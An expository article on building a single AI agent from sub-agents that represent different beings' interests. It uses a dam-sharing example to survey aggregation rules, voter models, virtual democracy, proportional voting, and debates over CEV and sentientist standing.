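# Building one AI agent from sub-agents that represent different beings

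## What is a composite agent, and why build one?

A composite agent is a single AI system that makes decisions by combining the outputs of several sub-agents. Each sub-agent proposes or evaluates actions on behalf of one being or group, such as a patient, a village, or a herd. Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with the values or interests of those it affects, and a composite agent is one approach to it when those interests conflict. The more usual approach is to train the system on one set of values meant to cover everyone.

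No single paper sets out the whole design. Its pieces come from modular reinforcement learning, where engineers divide a learning program into parts with separate goals; virtual voting systems, where a statistical model of one person's preferences, called a voter model, votes in that person's place; theories of an agent with several masters; theories of agency as a coalition; and, more recently, groups of language models that play the parts of different people. Terms vary by field, but the represented being, whose interests a sub-agent stands for, is usually called a "principal" or a "stakeholder".

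### A dam with three claimants

Suppose a program operates the gates of a dam through a dry summer. A farmer, a townsperson and a population of salmon all depend on the water, and the program must choose among three plans. The Irrigate plan sends nearly all the water to the fields and the town. The Share plan leaves some in the river. The Even plan leaves enough in the river for all three parties to do equally well. A sub-agent for each party scores every plan from 0 to 10 by how good it would be for that party.

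| Plan | Farmer | Townsperson | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Share | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, and they don't settle which option to choose. Two of the three parties do best under Irrigate, and the salmon do best under Even. Share is neither the best nor the worst option for any party.

Each column of the table is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for a given being. Utility applies to a whole course of events. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a study of one agent that acts for several principals, Critch and Russell (2017) define it over entire sequences of world states and do not require it to be a sum over moments. Reward, by contrast, is a number that a learning program receives at each step. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error to make its total reward large. The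 rule it arrives at, which gives an action for each situation, is called its policy.

A controller that moves its gates every hour cannot wait for the end of the summer to learn what each movement was worth. It needs an estimate of where each movement leads, and the Q-value is that estimate. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy from then on:

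Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With the reservoir half full, the farmer's sub-agent would assign one Q-value to opening the irrigation gate today and another to keeping it shut. Both values depend on tomorrow's gate settings, which the farmer's sub-agent does not decide alone in a composite agent.

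Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal when any alternative that gives one principal a higher expected utility gives some other principal a lower one. A fourth plan worth (5, 6, 5) to the farmer, the townsperson and the salmon would not be Pareto-optimal, since Even is better for two of them and no worse for the third. Irrigate, Share and Even are all Pareto-optimal, so the criterion rules out wasteful plans but doesn't help choose among these three, which is where the parties disagree.

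To go further, one usually needs what economists call an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a gain to one being is larger or smaller than a gain to another. In a move from Share to Irrigate, the farmer gains 2 points, the townsperson gains 3, and the salmon lose 4. Whether that is better overall depends on whether a point represents the same amount of good for each of them, and we can't tell that from the numbers alone. Doubling every number for the salmon would leave their ranking of the plans unchanged but increase their loss to 8.

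Engineers have run into this difficulty outside ethics too. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bunny with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, an agent that added up the modules' values settled at a lower score. Those modules stand for two goals of one animal, and the experimenters could judge the result by their own overall score. No such score exists for the farmer and the salmon unless somebody first decides how much each of them counts.

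### Sub-agents, world model, arbiter

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, gave the simplest description of such a system in its 2022 founding announcement. The system has several parts with different wants (different utility functions, for example), a world model that the parts share, and an aggregation mechanism such as voting. The group meant this as a toy model of a human being. People often have conflicting wants, so "alignment with" a person can mean several incompatible things. Applied to the AI instead of its user, the model describes a composite agent, which consists of sub-agents, a world model, and an arbiter (the component or rule that turns the sub-agents' outputs into one action). The toy model doesn't specify when such parts amount to one stable agent, and the group said that no formalism as good as game theory yet covered the relation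 between a whole and its parts.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) describe a design in which each sub-agent has its own reward function, runs its own learning process and gives a central arbiter a Q-value for every possible action. The arbiter adds the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars claim advantages for this over designs in which sub-agents only recommend an action, and the dam example shows one reason why the difference might matter. Recommendations alone would show that two sub-agents put Irrigate first and one puts Even first, but not that Share loses the farmer only 2 points or that Irrigate is close to a catastrophe for the fish.

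The world model predicts the results of an action. If the sub-agents share one, they all work from the same forecast of rainfall and river flow, and any remaining disagreement is about what is good for whom. Critch and Russell instead let each principal have its own model of the decision problem, with its own set of possible states, its own prior (the probabilities it assigns before new observations arrive), and its own probabilities for how the world changes and what the agent will observe. The principals need to agree only on the available actions, the possible observations and the number of time steps. They could then disagree about the dam partly because they expect different weather.

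Simpkins and Isbell's design lies somewhere in between. Each module sees only the part of the world that bears on its own goal, so that it has fewer states to learn. On a grid of 25 squares, the positions of the bunny, the wolf and the food make 25³ = 15,625 possible states, but a module that ignores either the wolf or the food has only 625 to learn. A salmon sub-agent could similarly follow flow and temperature and ignore the price of wheat, but it would then miss anything that affects the salmon through that price.

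Addition is only one way for an arbiter to choose an action. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that under a plain sum, a low-priority task with large rewards can still override a high-priority one, and its algorithm transforms the tasks so that a strict order of priority holds. Instead of combining values, Simpkins and Isbell's arbiter learns from its own reward which module should have control in each situation, so the wolf module takes over when the wolf is near. This difference matters more when the modules represent beings. A sum gives the salmon some influence on every movement of the gates, while delegation gives them complete control at some moments and none at the rest. The formula or voting procedure an arbiter uses to combine interests is called an aggregation rule, and much of what is morally at stake in a composite agent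 depends on which rule is chosen.

### The reasons for building one

Much work on alignment considers one AI system and one person. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that this "single-single" alignment is too narrow even where it succeeds. An agent that faithfully runs an online business for its owner may discriminate unfairly on price, or buy products that severely damage the environment. In *Aligned with whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including harm to outsiders. A dam controller that served the farmer perfectly would achieve direct alignment but could still leave the river dry.

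Kolt finds a precedent in law, where agents have long had several principals. A trustee, for instance, can have a duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially. But the precedent does not show who the beneficiaries of an AI system are, and Kolt leaves that question open. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks more broadly whether the interests of people not yet born, nonhuman animals and other sentient life count.

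Two papers dispute that ordinary alignment neglects third parties this much. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) holds that, because developers already train models to avoid harming others, an agent with a harmless objective is increasingly unlikely to adopt a plan that overtly hurts anyone. This is an inference from what the training covers, and it is limited to overt harm. It does not address cases like a river that runs low because of a hundred sensible irrigation decisions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), replying directly to Kolt, argues that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless already balances competing aims, and that trying to serve many stakeholders can become "paralytic" unless something settles whose preference counts. The second point is fair, and it applies fully to composite agents, because three sub-agents cannot jointly decide whether to open a gate without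 an aggregation rule.

The standard way to build a system that serves many beings is monolithic value learning, which trains an agent on one reward or preference model meant to cover everyone. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model that predicts which output people will prefer, and they then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. But people have different preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on the average will optimise for directness, which suits the 40% badly. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a system that is wrong for them in all three respects. *Fair Agents*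 (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that RLHF tends to treat disagreement between raters as noise.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups and found a poor match for several of them. Prompts meant to steer the models towards a particular group were not enough to correct it. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of averaging in a controlled setting. Replacing the usual procedure with one that keeps distinct patterns of preference apart while the reward is being learned raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The setting was free of noise, so bad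 data cannot explain the original gap. However, a good part of the gap remained, and the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

A pooled model also contains an aggregation rule, although nobody wrote it down. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring its effects by training the system once on everyone's data and once without person *n*'s, then checking how much better or worse the first system is for some other person *m*. Including one person's data helps those who share that person's preferences on the issues where the system's behavior changes, and harms those with opposing preferences. The farmer and the townsperson would influence the dam controller this way. Salmon can't compare pairs of outputs, so they would count only as far as the human raters cared about them. A composite agent would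 give the salmon their own column and require its designers to state how much weight that column gets. Whether this makes it safer or fairer than a monolithic agent depends on how well each part works.

### Three neighbouring ideas

A composite agent has one policy, with the conflict of interests inside it, unlike a population of separate AIs that each serve their own owner. Kolt describes two customers' AI agents, built by the same company, haggling over a price. Those agents have separate policies, and the price emerges from their interaction. The distinction is not always sharp. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) imagines a personal "representative agent" that models one person's likes and dislikes and makes them clear in collective decisions. This agent is a separate AI while it advises its owner, but it would become a sub-agent if a city fed thousands of such models into one controller.

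Software developers also use the word "sub-agent" for a component that takes on part of a job. In *ARCANE* (2025), a manager program directs worker programs, and the team tries to maximise the utility of a single stakeholder. If every member could observe that utility, they would have no conflict to resolve and would only need to coordinate. Voting also has a different purpose in such teams. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes systems that filter out unreliable outputs by having several agents answer a question independently and choosing the most common answer. A minority vote there is probably a mistake, unlike the salmon's vote against Irrigate. The two kinds of system may still be programmed in the same way. *Fair Agents*, for example, describes a tourism recommender in which each language model's prompt sets out its role, objectives and ranking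 rules. To tell the two kinds apart, one has to ask whether the parts differ in their jobs or in whose interests they serve.

Finally, a moral parliament is a philosophers' device for acting under uncertainty about ethics. Its delegates represent moral theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and a theory has more seats the more probable one thinks it is. In Gabriel's terms, these delegates represent values (what one morally ought to do), while a composite agent's sub-agents represent interests (what is good for someone). A utilitarian delegate would have a view on the farmer, the townsperson and the salmon all at once, while the salmon's sub-agent has a view only on what is good for salmon. The sub-agents would still be useful if we were certain about ethics, since the three parties would still need the same water. One machine could also use both devices. Whoever writes the arbiter's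 aggregation rule takes a moral position, and a designer unsure which position to take might leave that decision to a parliament of theories.

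## How can a sub-agent learn what a person wants?

A sub-agent that represents a person has to score plans the person has never seen. The dam controller moves its gates every hour, and no farmer will answer questions that often all summer. Designers usually ask the person a limited number of questions, then use a voter model to predict the person's answers from then on. When many such models vote on a decision, computer scientists call it virtual democracy.

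### From a person's choices to a vote

In virtual democracy, the designers describe each option by a list of features, show a person two options at a time, and record which one the person prefers. They fit a voter model to these choices. When a real decision comes up, each person's model predicts how that person would rank the available options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a substitute for the ideal of consulting the voters themselves every time.

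The voter model is usually a random-utility model. It assumes that people pick whichever option seems better to them at the moment, and that how good an option seems varies a little from one occasion to the next. In the version used by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the utility of option x is a random draw from a normal distribution:

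U(x) ~ N(β·x, ½)

Here x is the list of the option's features, β is a list of weights with one weight per feature, and β·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 1, so the probability that the voter prefers x to another option z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the two options are equally good and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

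Suppose the farmer has compared a few dozen pairs of watering plans, and the fitted weights are 0.6 for each unit of water sent to the fields and 0.2 for each unit left in the river. A new plan, A, sends 5 units to the fields and leaves 2 in the river, so its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. Plan B sends 4 and leaves 4, for a score of 3.2, and plan C sends 3 and leaves 3, for a score of 2.4. The model ranks the plans A, B, C. It gives a probability of Φ(0.2), or 58%, that the farmer prefers A to B, and Φ(1.0), or 84%, that the farmer prefers A to C. The ranking alone doesn't show that the first prediction is much less certain than the second.

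The Borda count is a common voting rule for the last step. Each voter gives no points to the option ranked last, one point to the next, and so on. In the dam example, the farmer and the townsperson both rank Irrigate first, Share second and Even third, and the salmon have the reverse order. Irrigate wins with 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, while Share gets 3 and Even gets 2. Irrigate would get the same score even if it killed every fish in the river, because the salmon's ranking shows only that it is their last choice, not how bad it is for them.

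### The Moral Machine and its average voter

The largest system of this kind drew on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A session has 13 dilemmas, each a choice between two outcomes in which different groups die. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They then fitted a separate set of weights on these features for each person.

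A car in an emergency has no time to consult more than a million models, so "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" averages all their weights into a single model, and the car chooses the outcome with the highest utility under that model. The paper proves that many familiar voting rules, including Borda, accept this same outcome when applied to the averaged model. Voters still don't count quite equally under these rules, because the averaging has already settled how much each one counts. The model assumes the same amount of randomness for everybody, so a person whose answers follow a clear pattern gets larger weights than a person whose answers look erratic, and pulls the average further.

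On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures measure how closely the averaged model matched that vote, not whether the individual models were right about the people. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the system against a real vote, since nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have decided together on each test dilemma.

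There is good reason to doubt the individual models, because the average voter had answered only about 14 questions. That is fewer than the 23 weights to be estimated, so quite different sets of weights could fit the same answers. In simulations with 20 artificial voters and only 10 features, the fitted models produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, they did so 74.6% of the time. In 2018, other researchers tried a remedy on the Moral Machine data. They assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. This improved the predictions, but it also pulls the model of anyone who has answered few questions towards the typical voter, which is a poor result for someone who is not typical.

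Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Visitors to the site may have known little about the dilemmas or clicked through them quickly, though the team expected much of this noise to cancel out. The list of features is contentious because it includes gender and profession, which many people think should have no bearing on who dies, and leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. The team meant the system as a proof of concept, for use only when no technical measure could avoid the crash and no legal rule settled what to do.

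### What averaging does to minorities

Averaging people's preferences may cancel out noise, but it also cancels out real disagreements. Suppose 60 of 100 townspeople give watering the public gardens a weight of +1, and the other 40, who want the water left in the river, give it −1. The average is +0.2, and a controller that follows it waters the gardens every week. Feffer and colleagues raised this objection to virtual democracy in 2023, showing that averaged models can give minority preferences less than their proportional influence. Keeping the 100 models separate is not enough alone to fix this, because a weekly majority vote would give the same result.

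Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, judge fairness over a long run of decisions. In each round, voters approve some of the options. If a group makes up 40% of the voters and its members agree in every round, about 40% of the decisions should be ones they approve. A group that agrees only half the time is entitled to half as much. The guarantee covers any set of voters who turn out to agree, so nobody has to list the minorities beforehand.

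One rule of this type, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter one unit of imaginary money. Each decision has a fixed price (the number of voters divided by the number of rounds), and only voters who approve of a decision pay for it. With 100 townspeople and 20 weeks, a decision costs 5 units, so the 40 who favour the river can pay for 8 weeks and the 60 who favour the gardens can pay for the other 12. The total number of rounds must be set before the rule starts. Proportional Approval Voting gives stronger guarantees but requires everyone's votes on every decision in advance. A dam controller that runs indefinitely could use neither rule, but it could use Sequential Phragmén, which decides round by round.

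Chandak and colleagues tested this on virtual voters built from Moral Machine responses. They grouped respondents by country because models of individual respondents were too inaccurate, and fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses. They also trained a combined model on 100 responses from each country. They then generated 100 rounds of decisions with 100 options each, and every country's model approved its favourite option in each round. The combined model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting, where the most approved option wins, in 84% of the rounds. The five proportional rules they tested spread satisfaction more equally than either method, and did better for the voter at the 25th percentile of satisfaction. Although the combined model was trained on equal amounts of data from every country, it behaved much more like a majority vote than a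 proportional blend of the countries' views.

The experiment was small and used options on which the countries disagreed strongly. When the team drew options at random, the countries' preferences were very similar, so a proportional rule had less to correct. Because a single model represents each country, a minority within a country also has no separate say in the vote. Proportional rules can lower average satisfaction, which approval voting maximizes by construction. But on data from elections in Colorado and one Californian county, Proportional Approval Voting came very close to that maximum and distributed satisfaction more equally.

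The harder question is whether winning some decisions can make up for losing others. Getting one's way in 8 weeks out of 20 is reasonable when the decisions are about public gardens, but the same share would be bad for the salmon if the river dried up in one of the 12 weeks they lost. Chandak and colleagues count every round equally, and suggest weighting rounds by importance as a possible extension.

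### Food donations in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a much smaller system that kept each voter's model separate and consulted all of them for every decision. The system was built for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers decided by hand who would get each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher had more than 100 to place. They often chose what was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers spent a year working with the people involved to build an algorithm that recommends recipients.

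The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the time since the last donation. A program fitted a random-utility model to each person's answers. Participants could also write an explicit rule by giving points to each feature, and could answer new comparisons if writing the rule had changed their mind. The researchers then showed them both models, with examples of what each would decide, and asked which represented them better. Fifteen people finished all the individual sessions.

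Kahng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that each voter made roughly 100 comparisons and that the voters' models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly. These voters knew the work, gave about seven times as many answers as the average Moral Machine voter, and judged a decision with seven features instead of 23. When a donation comes in, every voter's model ranks hundreds of possible recipients. A Borda count then combines the rankings, using weights that the stakeholders set for the four groups. The dispatcher sees the recommendations and makes the final decision.

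Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of past donations. Compared with the human dispatchers, it allocated more food to recipients with greater need without increasing the distance the food would travel. This is encouraging because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so reaching needier recipients tends to mean driving further. But a test on old records cannot show whether the recipients would have accepted the food, or whether volunteers would have signed up for those drives.

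The people who eat the food did not have models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and that the people eating the food generally knew nothing about how it arrived. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Nearly all the recruits were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

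These models also captured each participant's beliefs about how the food ought to be distributed. A composite agent needs something slightly different, which is each participant's own interests. The model of a volunteer who thinks that poor neighbourhoods should come first votes for longer drives. The Moral Machine also collected moral opinions from people whose own lives were not at stake. A farmer's sub-agent built this way might vote to leave water for the salmon because the farmer cares about them. If the salmon also had a sub-agent, their interests would count twice. To avoid this, the designers would have to ask the farmer which plan is better for the farm rather than which plan is right.

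### Voting with mistaken predictions

Predicting 90% of pairs correctly still leaves many errors in a long ranking. A ranking of 100 recipients contains 4,950 pairs, so about 495 would be in the wrong order if the same error rate held throughout. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same result on predictions with such errors as on people's true preferences.

They assumed that each predicted ranking is a random distortion of the voter's true ranking, with probability

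P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the predictions are noisier, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this assumption, neighbours in the true ranking often change places, and options far apart seldom do. They proved that the Borda count is robust. If one option's average score is ahead of another's by a large enough margin, the probability that prediction errors reverse them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes at all at the lowest noise levels. At higher levels its mistakes became rapidly rarer as the gap between the scores widened.

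Rules based on pairwise majorities lack this protection. For example, 55 of 100 voters might rank X first and Y second among ten options, while the other 45 rank Y first and X last. X then beats Y by 55 to 45. If the voter models swap neighbouring options one time in five, 11 of the 55 votes for X flip, but almost none of the 45 votes for Y do, because those rankings put X and Y at opposite ends. The predicted vote is then 56 to 44 for Y. Kahng and colleagues used rankings with this pattern to prove that every rule in the family can fail, even when all the true majorities are large.

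Even without errors, the Borda count puts Y ahead of X in this example, by 845 points to 495. The errors don't change that result, but someone who thinks the majority's first choice should win will say it was already wrong. The theorem shows that Borda reproduces its own result under noise, but it doesn't show that this result is the fairest. The rules can also come out equal on a different measure. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies voters who themselves make errors in turning utilities into rankings, and measures how far the winner falls short of the best achievable total utility. On that measure, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which is based on pairwise majorities, both have a worst-case loss that does not grow with the number of candidates.

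The proof for Borda also requires the errors to be independent across voters. If the designers leave out a feature that everybody cares about, all the models will err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help.

### Language models as stand-ins

A list of weights can only cover features that somebody thought of in advance. With a language model, people can explain what they want in their own words, and the model can then estimate how they would react to a proposal that nobody had foreseen. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) built a process that uses a language model to predict how well a given statement would express a particular person's view, and to write new statements that a particular set of people would rate highly. They proved that the process would choose a set of statements that represents the participants proportionally if the model did both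 tasks perfectly, and then tested how well it did them in practice.

In their trial, 100 US residents wrote down their opinions on abortion policy, and the process condensed these into five statements. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched each statement to an equal-sized group of these participants. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one said it did so less than "well". The team also reports that the language model accurately predicted how people would rate statements they had not seen.

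These are good results for summarising opinion, but a sub-agent that votes in a person's place has a harder job. On a subject like abortion, knowing roughly which side someone is on may be enough to pick one of five statements for them, but it would not be enough to choose between two irrigation plans that differ by a few hours of flow. A proper test of a replica would compare the model's answers to new questions with the person's own, and check whether the model does better than a guess based on the person's age, region and politics. The person would also answer the same questions again some weeks later, because people are not perfectly consistent. A model that matches someone's answers 80% of the time is doing very well if that person matches their own earlier answers 85% of the time.

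The most likely failure is that the model fills in what a person has not said with what similar people usually say, or with opinions it picked up in training. Elle's finding that prompts were not enough to bring reward models into line with particular social groups is some evidence for this, although it concerned groups and not individuals. A thousand replicas running on the same language model would share its biases, so their errors would not be independent, and the robustness of the Borda count would no longer protect the result of the vote. Language models have improved a great deal since this trial, which should make the predictions more accurate but does not make the replicas' errors independent.

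### Inspecting, correcting and withdrawing a voter model

Any of these models will sometimes be wrong about its person, who then needs a way to find the error and correct it. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) imagines how this could work for "voting avatars", programs that follow public debates and vote for one citizen each. Grandi proposes them partly as a remedy for low turnout. Only 8% of eligible citizens took part when Madrid held an electronic vote on renovating one of its main squares. In his story, a woman called Sylvia receives a daily agenda and usually ignores it. When she does look, she can read a short summary of the reasons for a proposed vote, with the articles and past decisions behind it, and a warning light shows if the vote clashes with positions she has taken before. One evening she finds that her avatar was about to vote against visas for refugees because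 of some dubious pages she had read out of curiosity. She discusses this with the avatar for five minutes, and it changes its position.

Grandi's avatars are a proposal, but the food-donation system has simple versions of some of these tools. Participants could look at their model's weights, see what it would decide in sample cases, retrain it, or choose the rule they had written instead. For each recommended recipient, the system shows the recipient's average rank from each stakeholder group and its standout features. The model is easy to inspect because it consists of a few weights. A volunteer who sees a heavier weight on distance than on poverty can tell at once whether that matches their priorities. A language model has no short list of weights like this, and its explanation of its vote may be plausible but inaccurate. Grandi names explanation as one of the main unsolved problems for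 avatars.

The questions asked during correction can also change a person's answers. Sylvia finds that the conversation helped her form a view on immigration. Lee and colleagues concluded that how a model is built may influence the beliefs people express through it. Some of this influence is desirable, since people often have no settled opinion until somebody asks. But an avatar that talks to its owner every day has many chances to shift the owner's views toward its own predictions, and its accuracy would then be very weak evidence that it had learned what the owner wants.

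Withdrawal is simple where the models stay separate, because the operator stops counting one ballot. From an average of N models, the operator can remove person i's weights by calculating (Nβ̄ − βᵢ)/(N − 1), where β̄ is the old average, as long as somebody has kept the individual weights. Keeping them is risky because, as Grandi points out, detailed records of how people would vote make vote buying and other pressure easier. He looks to cryptography for a solution. Removing someone whose answers helped train one shared model is harder, since the model may have to be trained again without those answers. There should also be a rule for people who stop taking part without formally withdrawing. Eight of the 23 participants in Pittsburgh left the study early because their jobs or schedules had changed, and a model built in the first session could go on voting for years on behalf of someone who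 no longer has anything to do with food donations.

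## Which beings get a sub-agent, and who speaks for those that cannot be asked?

The farmer and the townsperson can compare watering plans, and a program can fit a voter model to their answers. Salmon can't compare plans, so somebody else has to fill in their column of the table. Somebody first has to decide whether the salmon get a column at all, and whether it represents one fish or the whole population.

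### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three choices that designers must make whenever an AI system acts on the combined values of a group: standing (who or what belongs to the group), measurement (how to find out what each member values), and aggregation (how to combine those values into one guide to action). In a composite agent, the list of sub-agents fixes standing, the method of building each sub-agent fixes measurement, and the arbiter's rule fixes aggregation. Baum mainly has ethical views in mind, but designers face the same choices when the sub-agents represent interests.

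The choices about standing, measurement and aggregation can each change what a machine does. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its passengers, the people harmed by its energy use have no standing. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers programmed such cars. Measurement matters because people are inconsistent, so an environmentalist who drives fast teaches the car one thing through her driving and another through a questionnaire. Aggregation went wrong in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from every conversation, so a small group of persistent users could teach it obscenities that many other people did not want.

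Designers can't avoid these choices by leaving them to the AI. Suppose they tell the dam controller to ask everyone affected whether salmon should count. If "everyone" means the farmer and the townsperson, the salmon have no say in their own standing. If it includes the salmon, the designers have already decided that salmon count. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men. A more intelligent controller might discover whether salmon feel pain, but this would change who counts only if it already had a rule that pain matters. It could also revise the list later, as many countries have extended the vote, but only through a procedure that somebody chose at the start. Even with a fixed moral theory such as utilitarianism, the designers still have to decide whose welfare the machine adds up.

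### Humans only, or every sentient being?

The best-known proposal that gives standing only to humans is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as doing what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

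Adrià Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), extends this to all sentient beings, meaning those whose experiences can feel good or bad. Without altering the animals themselves, the AI would build a detailed model of each mind, work out how that mind's wishes would change with more knowledge and more time to think, and act on the wishes that fit together.

Moret imagines a company that extrapolates only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men. On reflection, these people might care about everyone else as much as about themselves, but those left out would have good reason not to rely on it. Animals face the same risk under CEV, and Moret thinks theirs is greater, since people tend to care less about animals than about one another and have built factory farms. Digital minds (software that can have experiences) might be in even more danger. They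 would be easy to copy, and people might not notice that they were suffering, so neglect could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

Arbital gives a reason to think that animals would be protected even if only humans had standing. CEV is not a majority vote, so a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But a note added to the page in 2023 describes how badly this kind of bargaining can go under some rules. In one version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the negotiations fail. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand the entire future in return for not doing so. Yudkowsky agrees that this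 rules out such a fallback.

In the dam example, indirect concern has to be quite strong to change the controller's choice. Suppose the salmon have no sub-agent, but the farmer and the townsperson each value a point for the salmon half as much as a point for themselves. Adding up their scores gives Irrigate 21, Share 20 and Even 18, the same totals as with one salmon sub-agent and no human concern for the salmon. The controller would switch to Share only if each of them valued a point for the salmon more than 0.625 times as much as a point for themselves.

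The other main defence of humans-only standing is political. Humans, unlike other animals, can build a superintelligent AI or fight over who controls it. Rival groups might agree on a rule as simple as "every living human counts equally", but agreement would be harder if each group could add animals, forests or ancestors to the list. Yudkowsky also thinks it fair for people who care about animals to spend some of their own influence on protecting them. Moret replies that young children, and adults who have never heard of AI, have no bargaining power either, yet Yudkowsky thinks it would be unfair to exclude them. This is a good reply to the claim about fairness, but it doesn't solve the political problem, and Moret accepts that pushing for SCEV against powerful opponents could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

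SCEV has technical problems too. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could reason philosophically, and some critics doubt that the question makes sense for a creature with no views about its own wishes. An AI that deliberately created digital minds but misjudged their suffering could do more harm than one that ignored them. Because of such risks, Moret concludes that it is unclear whether anyone should try to build SCEV, even though it would be better than CEV if it worked.

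Future beings are also difficult to represent. SCEV acts on the wishes of those who exist at the time of each decision and adds newcomers as they arrive. Moret rejects counting everyone who would exist after the action, since an AI could satisfy that rule by creating huge numbers of minds that are easy to please. But under Moret's rule, when the controller decides to drain an aquifer today, the interests of a child born in 50 years count only if somebody already alive cares about them.

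The essay *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that any choice of which minds to include already reflects the values of whoever makes it. This applies to choosing all sentient beings as much as to choosing all humans. A composite agent can at least avoid the puzzle of what a squirrel would think after years of reflection, because a sub-agent for an animal's interests needs to know only what is good for the animal.

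### How many salmon are there?

Giving the salmon standing doesn't settle how many sub-agents they get. If the arbiter adds up the scores, and every salmon sub-agent gives the same ones, the totals are:

| Salmon sub-agents | Irrigate | Share | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 35 | 36 |

The controller switches from Irrigate to Share to Even, although no plan has become better or worse for any fish. Giving one salmon sub-agent four times the weight would have the same effect as adding three more. The number of sub-agents also affects the result under other rules. Under a Borda count, two salmon sub-agents produce a three-way tie, and three make Even the winner.

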